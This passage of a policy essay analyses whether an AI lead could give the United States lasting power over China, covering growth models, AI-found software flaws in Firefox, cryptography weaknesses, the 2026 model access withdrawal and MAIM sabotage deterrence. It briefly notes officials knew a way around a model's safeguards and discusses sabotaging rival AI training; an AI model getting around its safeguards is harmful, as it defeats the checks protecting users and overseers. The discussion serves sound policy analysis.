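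Pimpale is less hopeful about treaties because he thinks a leader on course to defeat its rival's nuclear forces has no incentive to accept limits that would benefit only the rival.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant by growing much faster than other countries. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this possibility because it would not require attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

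If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size never changes. But AI and robots could let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output and then more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size raises growth.

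Suppose each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and initially grows at 5 per cent a year, the other starts with 40 per cent and initially grows at 3.3 per cent. The larger bloc's share reaches 67 per cent after 10 years, 86 per cent after 18 and 98 per cent shortly before year 20. The formula gives infinite output at year 20, so it can describe only a limited period of acceleration. Forethought also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

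Trade makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would be the larger bloc and would outgrow it. The leader needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, that AI could raise the American share to about 70 per cent, roughly the result if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

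Copying is the most serious obstacle to such a lead. A follower can adopt technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Forethought also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German factories might then use American AI to build advanced robots, and Germany would have the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did all the sensitive research, because no human employee would know the secrets.

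*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of the same question, simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times, varying how fast technology spreads, how much AI improves through use and how quickly each side builds hardware. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

That share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability. One setting controls whether a technological lead tends to grow by itself, as it would if AI improved AI. About five eighths of that setting's range allowed this, and runs in that part of the range produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The published totals imply that roughly 78 per cent of runs with a self-reinforcing lead reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The length of the initial lead mattered less. When investment responded quickly,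 extending the lead from three months to two years raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent.

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it, and it leaves out alliances and political responses. Sytsma also says that economic dominance is not the same as the power to coerce. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, by Winter-Levy's estimate, and still cannot make it do much that it strongly opposes. A country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's could do without many trade agreements. But to stop a nuclear-armed rival from building data centres, it would still need the rival's consent or a way to defeat its weapons, though it could spend far more on finding such a way.

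### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Good evidence that labs use AI heavily, but not of how much faster it makes them | A lab's progress accelerates without a matching increase in chips or staff |
| A small lead becomes a large gap | Weak, since the best Chinese models are still months behind rather than years | Chinese labs take longer to match each new American model than the last |
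| Better AI brings decisive weapons | Some for cyber attack, little for other weapons | An AI-designed weapon or sensor succeeds in field trials years earlier than planners expected |
| The leader can defeat nuclear retaliation | Conjecture | Interceptors become cheaper than the missiles and decoys they must stop, or a navy can follow all of a rival's submarines for months |
| The leader keeps its position | Conjecture, and the American experience of 1945 to 1949 counts against it | A leader stops a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme without a war or a deal |
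| One country outgrows the rest | Conjecture | Its economy grows tens of percentage points faster than others for several years, and they fail to copy its technology |

The time Chinese labs need to match each new American model is the most useful early sign, because outsiders can measure it. If it rose from under a year to several years while AI did most of the research, a decisive advantage would become a much more serious possibility. Signs that nuclear retaliation was becoming unreliable might come late or not at all. Outsiders would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but probably not software that could find missile trucks in existing satellite images.

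## Which effects of a temporary lead remain after rivals catch up?

Nobody has shown that a lead in AI can last indefinitely, and a lead of six or seven months would normally end before governments could sign a treaty. But a country can use those months to do things that a rival cannot undo by catching up. If it repairs the software of its power grid, the repairs remain after the lead ends. It may also learn a rival's secrets, or sell its technology to countries that would find it expensive to switch.

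### Repairing software before others can attack it

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, an ability that helps both defenders and attackers. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used it to search their own code before attackers could get anything similar.

The best public record of the results comes from the web browser Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found nearly three quarters of the 423, with 271 fixed in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 in other releases. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as serious, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them, although an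 attacker can seldom take over the browser with only one flaw.

Mozilla's earlier work also contributed to this result. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, and Mozilla had found many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. It had also built software that let a model test the possible flaws it found and discard false alarms. An organisation without this preparation would have gained less from early access.

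A repaired flaw stays repaired when rivals get an equally good model. But developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, and a better model may find old flaws that earlier models missed. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reported in November that the Firefox team was still using frontier models to find and fix flaws, and that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. Changes to a program's basic design may protect it for longer. Firefox's engineers had earlier closed off a whole route of attack instead of fixing each flaw along it, and Mozilla's records show that AI models tried that route many times without success.

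Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks defenders will have the advantage even after attackers get the same tools. Holley says an excellent human researcher could have found every flaw Mythos found, but only at great cost. Once searching is cheap, developers can search their whole program for flaws, including code they haven't released yet. This works for a project with enough engineers, but Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out that unpaid volunteers still maintain much of the software the internet depends on. Holley warned that many of them have neither access to the best models nor time to act on the results.

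Anthropic's own figures suggest this limit is serious. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs probably went uncounted, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model already on sale.

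A temporary lead improves security only as fast as people can write and install software fixes. If a hospital takes ten months to update its systems and rivals need eight to match the leading model, the hospital is still exposed when they catch up.

Anthropic's partners were the only ones with a model this strong for just a short time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached what it classes as a "critical" level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That was less than five months after Mythos Preview, though OpenAI sets its own threshold, so reaching it does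 not prove that the two models were equal. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals, according to an update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Much still needed to be repaired by then. In late August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

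Repairs to shared software also do little for the leader's bargaining position. A Firefox user in Shanghai gets the same update as one in Chicago. In the earlier example, two states could share benefits worth 100 with a deal, and each would get 20 without one. If repairs made both states safer and raised what each would get without a deal to 25, they would still split the benefits evenly. If the leader repaired only its own military systems, only its no-deal value would rise to 25, and a deal would give it 52.5 and its rival 47.5. The leader would keep that 2.5-point gain until the rival repaired its own systems.

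### Using a weakness to gather intelligence

A government that learns of a flaw can also keep quiet and use it to spy. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Repairs would eventually shut such an intruder out, but the intruder would keep any documents it had copied.

If a government finds a flaw in software that both countries use, it can release a fix, which also protects the rival, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves its own citizens exposed.

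Secret intelligence can have a lasting effect if it influences the terms of a treaty. During the Washington naval conference of 1921, an American codebreaking office led by Herbert Yardley read Japan's diplomatic telegrams. In late November it decoded instructions that allowed the Japanese delegates, as a last resort, to accept the 10 to 6 ratio of American to Japanese capital ship tonnage that they were publicly resisting. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, could then hold firm with little fear that Japan would walk out. Yardley revealed the operation in 1931, but the ratio stayed in force until the end of 1936. Hughes had proposed 10 to 6 before he saw the telegram, so he might have got it anyway.

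Comparable evidence for AI would be hard to find, because a government that had used a model this way would try to keep that use secret for years.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website or an update is genuine. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code won't remove them.

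The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries publicly on 2 December. The joint statement doesn't name the affected systems, and the companies are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the US government knew before other governments did.

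In principle, it could have used that time to protect its own communications and read those of other countries. There is no public evidence that it read any. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and the British prime minister's office agreed that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

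The advantage is limited because a replacement already exists. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards, which cryptographers had designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses don't affect them. Anyone may use them, and once a bank in Beijing has switched, nobody can use those weaknesses to read its new messages.

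How long the advantage lasts depends less on when rivals catch up in AI than on when each target switches. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their switch to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives the most important services until 2031 and the rest until 2035. Messages recorded before the switch remain vulnerable afterwards. If a ministry switches in 2031 and its messages have to stay secret for ten years, a spy who stored the last messages sent before the switch could still learn something useful from them in 2041.

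American codebreakers exploited a brief Soviet mistake for decades. In 1942, Soviet code makers printed duplicates of some pages of random numbers for encrypting telegrams, though each page was meant to be used only once. Moscow later stopped using the duplicates, but the United States had kept copies of the telegrams and worked on them until 1980. In 1949, the telegrams helped identify Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos.

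The US government cannot count on being the only one that knows about the new weaknesses. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third could probably do the same, and the two companies point out in their joint statement that American labs are not the only research labs. The announcement also reduced the head start, because every other government learned from it that old systems were worth searching for weaknesses and worth replacing.

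### What the June 2026 withdrawal showed foreign customers

A leader can also gain influence over countries that come to depend on its models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

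According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It thought the danger was small because other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

The order interrupted defensive work in allied countries. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, had access to Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical infrastructure, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The order cut off a water company in an allied country just as it would have cut off a company in China.

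G7 leaders met in France a few days later. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that President Emmanuel Macron said sharing Mythos was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Clubic reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared the concern. Delegates discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced American models, but the summit ended without an agreement on it.

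European leaders asked for both access and independence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the G7 that it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the case showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers.

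At the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it. If access to American models became the reward for joining, the United States would have a form of go-it-alone power over countries with no comparable supplier.

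Independence would be hard to achieve. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin called on Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen noted that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity supply needed, and that the French company Mistral has fallen far behind. In its action plan of 7 July, the Commission acknowledged that frontier AI comes mainly from outside the European Union (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

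Businesses seemed less alarmed than politicians. While the models were still unavailable, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that most European companies were putting productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty (*Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*). The European Union relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products and services.

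Washington made no public demand of its allies in return for restoring access, so the episode shows that they were vulnerable but not that the United States could win concessions from them. The episode's most lasting effect may be to weaken American influence, because foreign governments now have a concrete reason to pay for alternatives, which will remain even if they never lose access again. So far they have mostly made statements and plans. Spending money on models that are worse than the American ones would be stronger evidence of this effect.

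### Exports and technical standards

Anthropic recommends promoting exports of American AI so that Chinese suppliers can't establish themselves first. The Trump administration has the same aim. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software.

Some parts of such a package would outlast a lead in models. A country that has built data centres around one company's chips, trained its engineers on them and signed long contracts would lose money by switching, even if a rival's products were as good. Replacing telecommunications equipment, for example, can be slow and expensive. In 2020 Britain gave its mobile operators until the end of 2027 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks. US regulators estimated that small operators would need almost $5 billion to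 replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

Both governments went ahead anyway, and the installed equipment doesn't seem to have given Beijing much say over British or American telecommunications rules. Poorer countries may have less choice, since they would find it harder to pay for replacements.

The models themselves are easier to replace. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, sells Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the company advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and concludes that every American attempt to protect the lead gives others another reason to find a way around it. Fugu Ultra still depends on other labs' models, so it protects customers against losing one supplier but not against losing all of them.

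Technical standards can last even longer than equipment, because every product that follows a standard makes it harder to change. But whoever writes a standard doesn't necessarily control it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, such as a calendar or a database. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation that several companies support. Anthropic's design remains in use, but competitors can build on it without Anthropic's permission.

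### The United States and internet names

The United States kept formal authority over internet names long after other countries had come online. Every name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and computers find the machines responsible for each of these domains through a single master list, the root zone. American contractors maintained the list from the start because the US government had paid for much of the early research. Two of the original domains, .gov and .mil, still belong to the US government and military.

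In 1998 the Commerce Department handed coordination of domain names to a new non-profit organisation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The department expected to withdraw completely by autumn 2000, but it kept the authority to approve changes to the root zone until 1 October 2016. American authority therefore lasted eight years after China overtook the United States in internet users in 2008.

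Other governments tried to end US supervision of internet names sooner. At a United Nations summit that concluded in Tunis in 2005, countries including China, Brazil and Iran wanted governments to take over this role jointly. The United States had declared a few months earlier that it would keep the role. The summit left ICANN in place and created a forum where governments, companies and others could discuss internet policy but not decide it.

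The objectors had no good alternative to a deal. A country could set up its own root zone, but if its list disagreed with the common one, the same address could lead to different places, and that country would lose more than everyone else. Each new user made the common list more valuable, whichever government supervised it.

The United States also kept its position partly by making little use of it. It is not known to have removed any rival country's domain. Doing so would have given other countries a strong reason to build a separate system. American officials did intervene in smaller matters, such as by asking ICANN in 2005 to delay a domain for pornography.

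In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role in overseeing the internet's domain name system, but that it would not accept a replacement led by governments. ICANN, which manages the system, remained a Californian non-profit in which governments mainly give advice. The United States therefore decided what replaced its own authority, on terms close to those it had defended at the 2005 UN summit in Tunis.

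AI models don't need a common root zone, so France could use a French model while Germany used an American one. A service that works only if everyone shares it would give an early leader a better chance of repeating the American experience. One example would be a register that lets websites look up which company is responsible for an AI agent. If agents worldwide relied on a single register, the country that hosted it could influence its rules for years after losing the lead in models, provided it didn't cut other countries off.

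## How do rivals respond before the lead takes full effect?

The governments that objected to American supervision of internet names had no good way to end it early, but a country that fears a rival's lead in AI has more options. Several of them work best before the lead has grown.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it is still strong, even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Powell (2006) worked out when this happens in *War as a Commitment Problem*. The rising state can offer its rival large concessions now, but it cannot credibly promise to maintain them once it is stronger.

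Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of that and give the rest to the winner. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 56 a year (70 per cent of 80). If it waits, the rising state will accept no less than the 48 a year it could expect from a later war (60 per cent of 80), which leaves the declining state at most 52.

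The rising state could try to make up the difference by handing over all 100 this year. The declining state would then get 44 more this year than it would from war, but 4 less in every later year. If the benefits last more than 12 years, even this offer is too small and the declining state attacks.

When both states care enough about the future, the condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example d is 0.2, so the declining state attacks if that chance will rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the benefits, the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible. In this model, two countries that could devastate each other with nuclear weapons therefore have no reason to fight a preventive war, however fast one of them is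 rising.

Powell's argument also applies to less destructive ways of using power to secure a share of the benefits. As a rough guide, if a measure destroyed only 5 per cent of the benefits, an expected shift of just over 5 percentage points would justify it.

Either the United States or China could be the declining power in AI. If the American lead compounds, China's position gets worse every year, which gives China a reason to act early. If China is catching up, the United States has that reason instead, and its chip controls are a mild form of preventive action.

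### Bargaining over the source of power

A rising state could also calm its rival by giving up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that divide both territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. In the model, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power. In the example above, the rising state could give up enough weapons to keep its chance of winning at 55 per cent or less. Its rival would then do at least as well by waiting.

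Chadefaux points to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over the missiles that were about to change the balance of power. He also cites France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back 10 kilometres from the German border, but Germany still declared war on France four days later.

Chadefaux argues that such bargains become harder when third countries are involved, domestic politics interferes, or the same resource serves several purposes. All three apply to AI. In his basic model, weapons are useful only in war, so a state that gives them up loses nothing else, but AI chips also earn money and support research. If the American government limited its own labs to reassure Beijing, it would also weaken the country against every other state, and it would have to overcome opposition from the companies that own most of the chips.

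The model also assumes that each state knows the other's strength and that the two can trade strength in any amount. Compute is the only part of an AI lead that comes close to meeting these conditions, so a bargain over the source of the lead would have to be mostly about chips.

### The choices open to a rival

A rival can accept the lead. Britain let the United States overtake it in the 20th century without a fight, and Soviet leaders let their state dissolve in 1991 without a major war. Acceptance is easier when the weaker country trusts the stronger one, or when it has no means of competing.

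A rival that does not want to accept the leader's terms can seek a deal early, while it can still offer not to compete or interfere. It can also stall, which makes sense if it expects to catch up. The Soviet Union discussed the Baruch Plan while it was building its own bomb, so a government can negotiate and race at the same time.

Rivals can also make threats that don't involve AI. China dominates the processing of rare earths, so it could respond to AI-based pressure by threatening to restrict their supply. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes China's list of export-controlled technologies as a store of leverage over countries that depend on Chinese production.

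Foreign governments have tried most of these methods on Iran's nuclear programme. They imposed sanctions, damaged its equipment with the Stuxnet computer worm, made a deal in 2015 and bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be much more dangerous, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

### Deterrence by sabotage

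*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability. It argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, so each would disable the other's most threatening projects. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to try to build such an AI. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

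The sabotage would begin with covert measures, such as interfering with a model's training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier AI is easy to attack. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

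Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that stops its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. A government that carries on might therefore be no worse off, and it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat of sabotage would still slow such a government down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch training closely and can restore the last good copy of a model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. A government that wanted to threaten more than a delay would have to threaten targets outside AI, which would carry a greater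 risk of war.

#### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals would have a clear case for sabotage if a huge fleet of AIs were building the next generation of AI without human researchers. But labs automate their research gradually. MIRI compares this to salami tactics, because no single step would clearly justify an attack. MIRI also fears that the final stage could go too fast for rivals to respond.

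Hendrycks and Khoja expect that stage to take months or years. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. This comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because an attack that blacks out a country is obvious to everyone, while a lab can automate its research in private.

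#### Detection

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would watch chips and data centres, so they could miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for dominance.

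False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence were good. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency judges nine projects in ten correctly. Out of 100 projects, it would raise about 14 alarms, and nine or ten of them would be false.

Accurate information can be dangerous too. In Powell's account, Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, because it was not willing to concede as much as he wanted. A government that confirmed its worst fears about a rival's AI might also decide to attack.

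Another difficulty, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is that labs would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds that a victim might struggle to identify its attacker, and he finds it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation.

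MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that governments will be tempted to sabotage than as a way to achieve stability. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this temptation would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM, and Powell's condition explains why, since a government has much less to lose from covert sabotage than from war. But the critics' doubts about detection remain largely unanswered. The inspections that would help most require the rival's consent, and to get it a government would have to threaten sabotage before it could see what it was threatening.

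Unreliable sabotage could still reduce what a lead is worth in negotiations. In the earlier example, no-deal values of 40 and 20 led to a 60 to 40 split. If the rival had an even chance of erasing the leader's advantage through sabotage, without lowering its own no-deal value, the leader could expect only 30 without a deal, and the split would be 55 to 45.

### Racing at an expected loss

Supporters of racing often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* sets out their view with illustrative numbers before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

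The danger of an accident can change this. Suppose both sides lose 2 on average from possible accidents if either side races. If the other side holds back, racing is now worth 2 and holding back is worth 3. If the other side races, the danger exists either way, so racing is worth 0 and holding back −2. Each side then does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first published in December 2025, deals with the case in which each side expects the other to go ahead. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. If the AGI is safe, the players divide its value. If it is not, both suffer the same catastrophe. Their payoffs are

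first mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the damage to each player if it is not, I is the cost of deploying it, and S is the second mover's share of the value.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect which they prefer. Players want to go first when V is above I / [(1 − 2S)π]. But deployment has a positive expected value for the first mover only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Between these two values is the model's "suicide region", where players want to go first even though the first mover should expect a loss.

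For example, suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe. If a safe AGI is worth 40 to the first mover and nothing to the second, the first mover can expect −18 and the second −40. Both would do better, at 0, if nobody deployed it, but each would rather move first and expect −18 than move second and expect −40. A worse catastrophe would not stop them, because it would lower both figures equally.

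The result depends heavily on the second mover's share:

| Second mover's share | Players want to go first if V is above | Deployment pays only if V is above | Values at which they race at an expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 to 62.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 83 | 25 to 83 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104 | 62.5 to 104 |
| 45% | 125 | 114 | None |
| 50% | Never | 125 | None |

Giving the second mover a small share shifts the danger to more valuable AI rather than removing it. At a value of 40, the players stop wanting to go first once that share is just over a third. The whole danger region disappears when the share reaches about 44 per cent.

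The paper puts the follower's share of the long-term benefits near zero because it assumes the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, for which the evidence is weak. A follower that matched the leader within months might get almost half of those benefits, but the model excludes this case because the game ends at the first deployment. If the benefits were split 50.6 to 49.4, as in the earlier example of a seven-month lead, players would want to go first only if AGI were worth more than 1,000.

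The model also starts when the race is under way. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to race. Both players in that model can hold back if the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

Governments act on what they believe, however, and if both are convinced that whoever wins in AI wins everything, they may race as if the second mover's share were zero, even if it would really be close to half. Confidence in one's own safety work strengthens the incentive to go first. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With the numbers above, going first reduces the expected damage by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. If it expected to get nothing as second mover, it would go first even if AGI had no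 other value.

### Does a large lead make a rival more willing to negotiate?

Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said something similar during the Beijing summit in May 2026, when he told CNBC that the two countries could have good discussions about AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

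This is reasonable, since a country that cannot catch up has the most to fear if talks fail, and a treaty may be its only way to restrain the leader. But Bessent only doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. His remark mainly explains why Washington was willing to talk and is little evidence of Beijing's reasons.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, argues that China would act before the United States could dictate terms. A lead can also make the leader less willing to accept limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

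The timing of the talks does not support Anthropic's claim. The first dialogue, in May 2024, produced no results, though the gap measured by Epoch AI was then at its widest, about 14 months. China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, when Mozilla put open-weight models only 4.4 months behind. The gap apparently widened again that autumn as the United States tightened its chip controls, but China neither broke off the talks nor offered to limit its own labs.

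A few meetings cannot establish a pattern, especially since trade disputes and a change of American president also affected them. But if a large lead made China more willing to negotiate, the results so far should have come in the opposite order.

#### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* noted that the proposal came while talks with Washington on AI safety were making progress. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final.

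According to ChinaTalk, the draft would require developers to get a licence to export the weights or private code of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The rules would also apply when a foreign company takes over Chinese technology. Meta had agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal collapsed after a Chinese security review.

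Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors read the proposal as a signal that steadier relations with the West do not mean China will stand still, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). His reading fits a government that expects to own technology worth protecting. The draft's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would apply mainly to future models, since the largest Chinese training runs had used only about a fifth of that. But the threshold is weak evidence of Beijing's expectations, because California's AI law uses the same one and the ministry said it had consulted international practice.

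The controls would give China little leverage over the United States for now, because they exempt technology that is already public, including the many Chinese open-weight models, and American labs have stronger models. The controls also do not limit what Chinese labs may build at home, so they are not a concession to American pressure.

China's stated reasons for its proposed AI export controls overlap with American concerns. The commerce ministry warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire AI that writes malicious code, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In May, Bessent had also said that one aim of the talks was to keep models away from non-state actors. Both governments have this worry whichever of them is ahead, and it may explain their limited cooperation better than the size of the American lead does.

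## Can an agreement be designed so that moving first gains less?

Washington and Beijing have some reason to cooperate whichever is ahead, but each still gains by improving its position before they bargain over limits. Negotiators can try to reduce that gain, and this may be easiest before anyone knows who will win.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could make a binding agreement that whichever country develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a government should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

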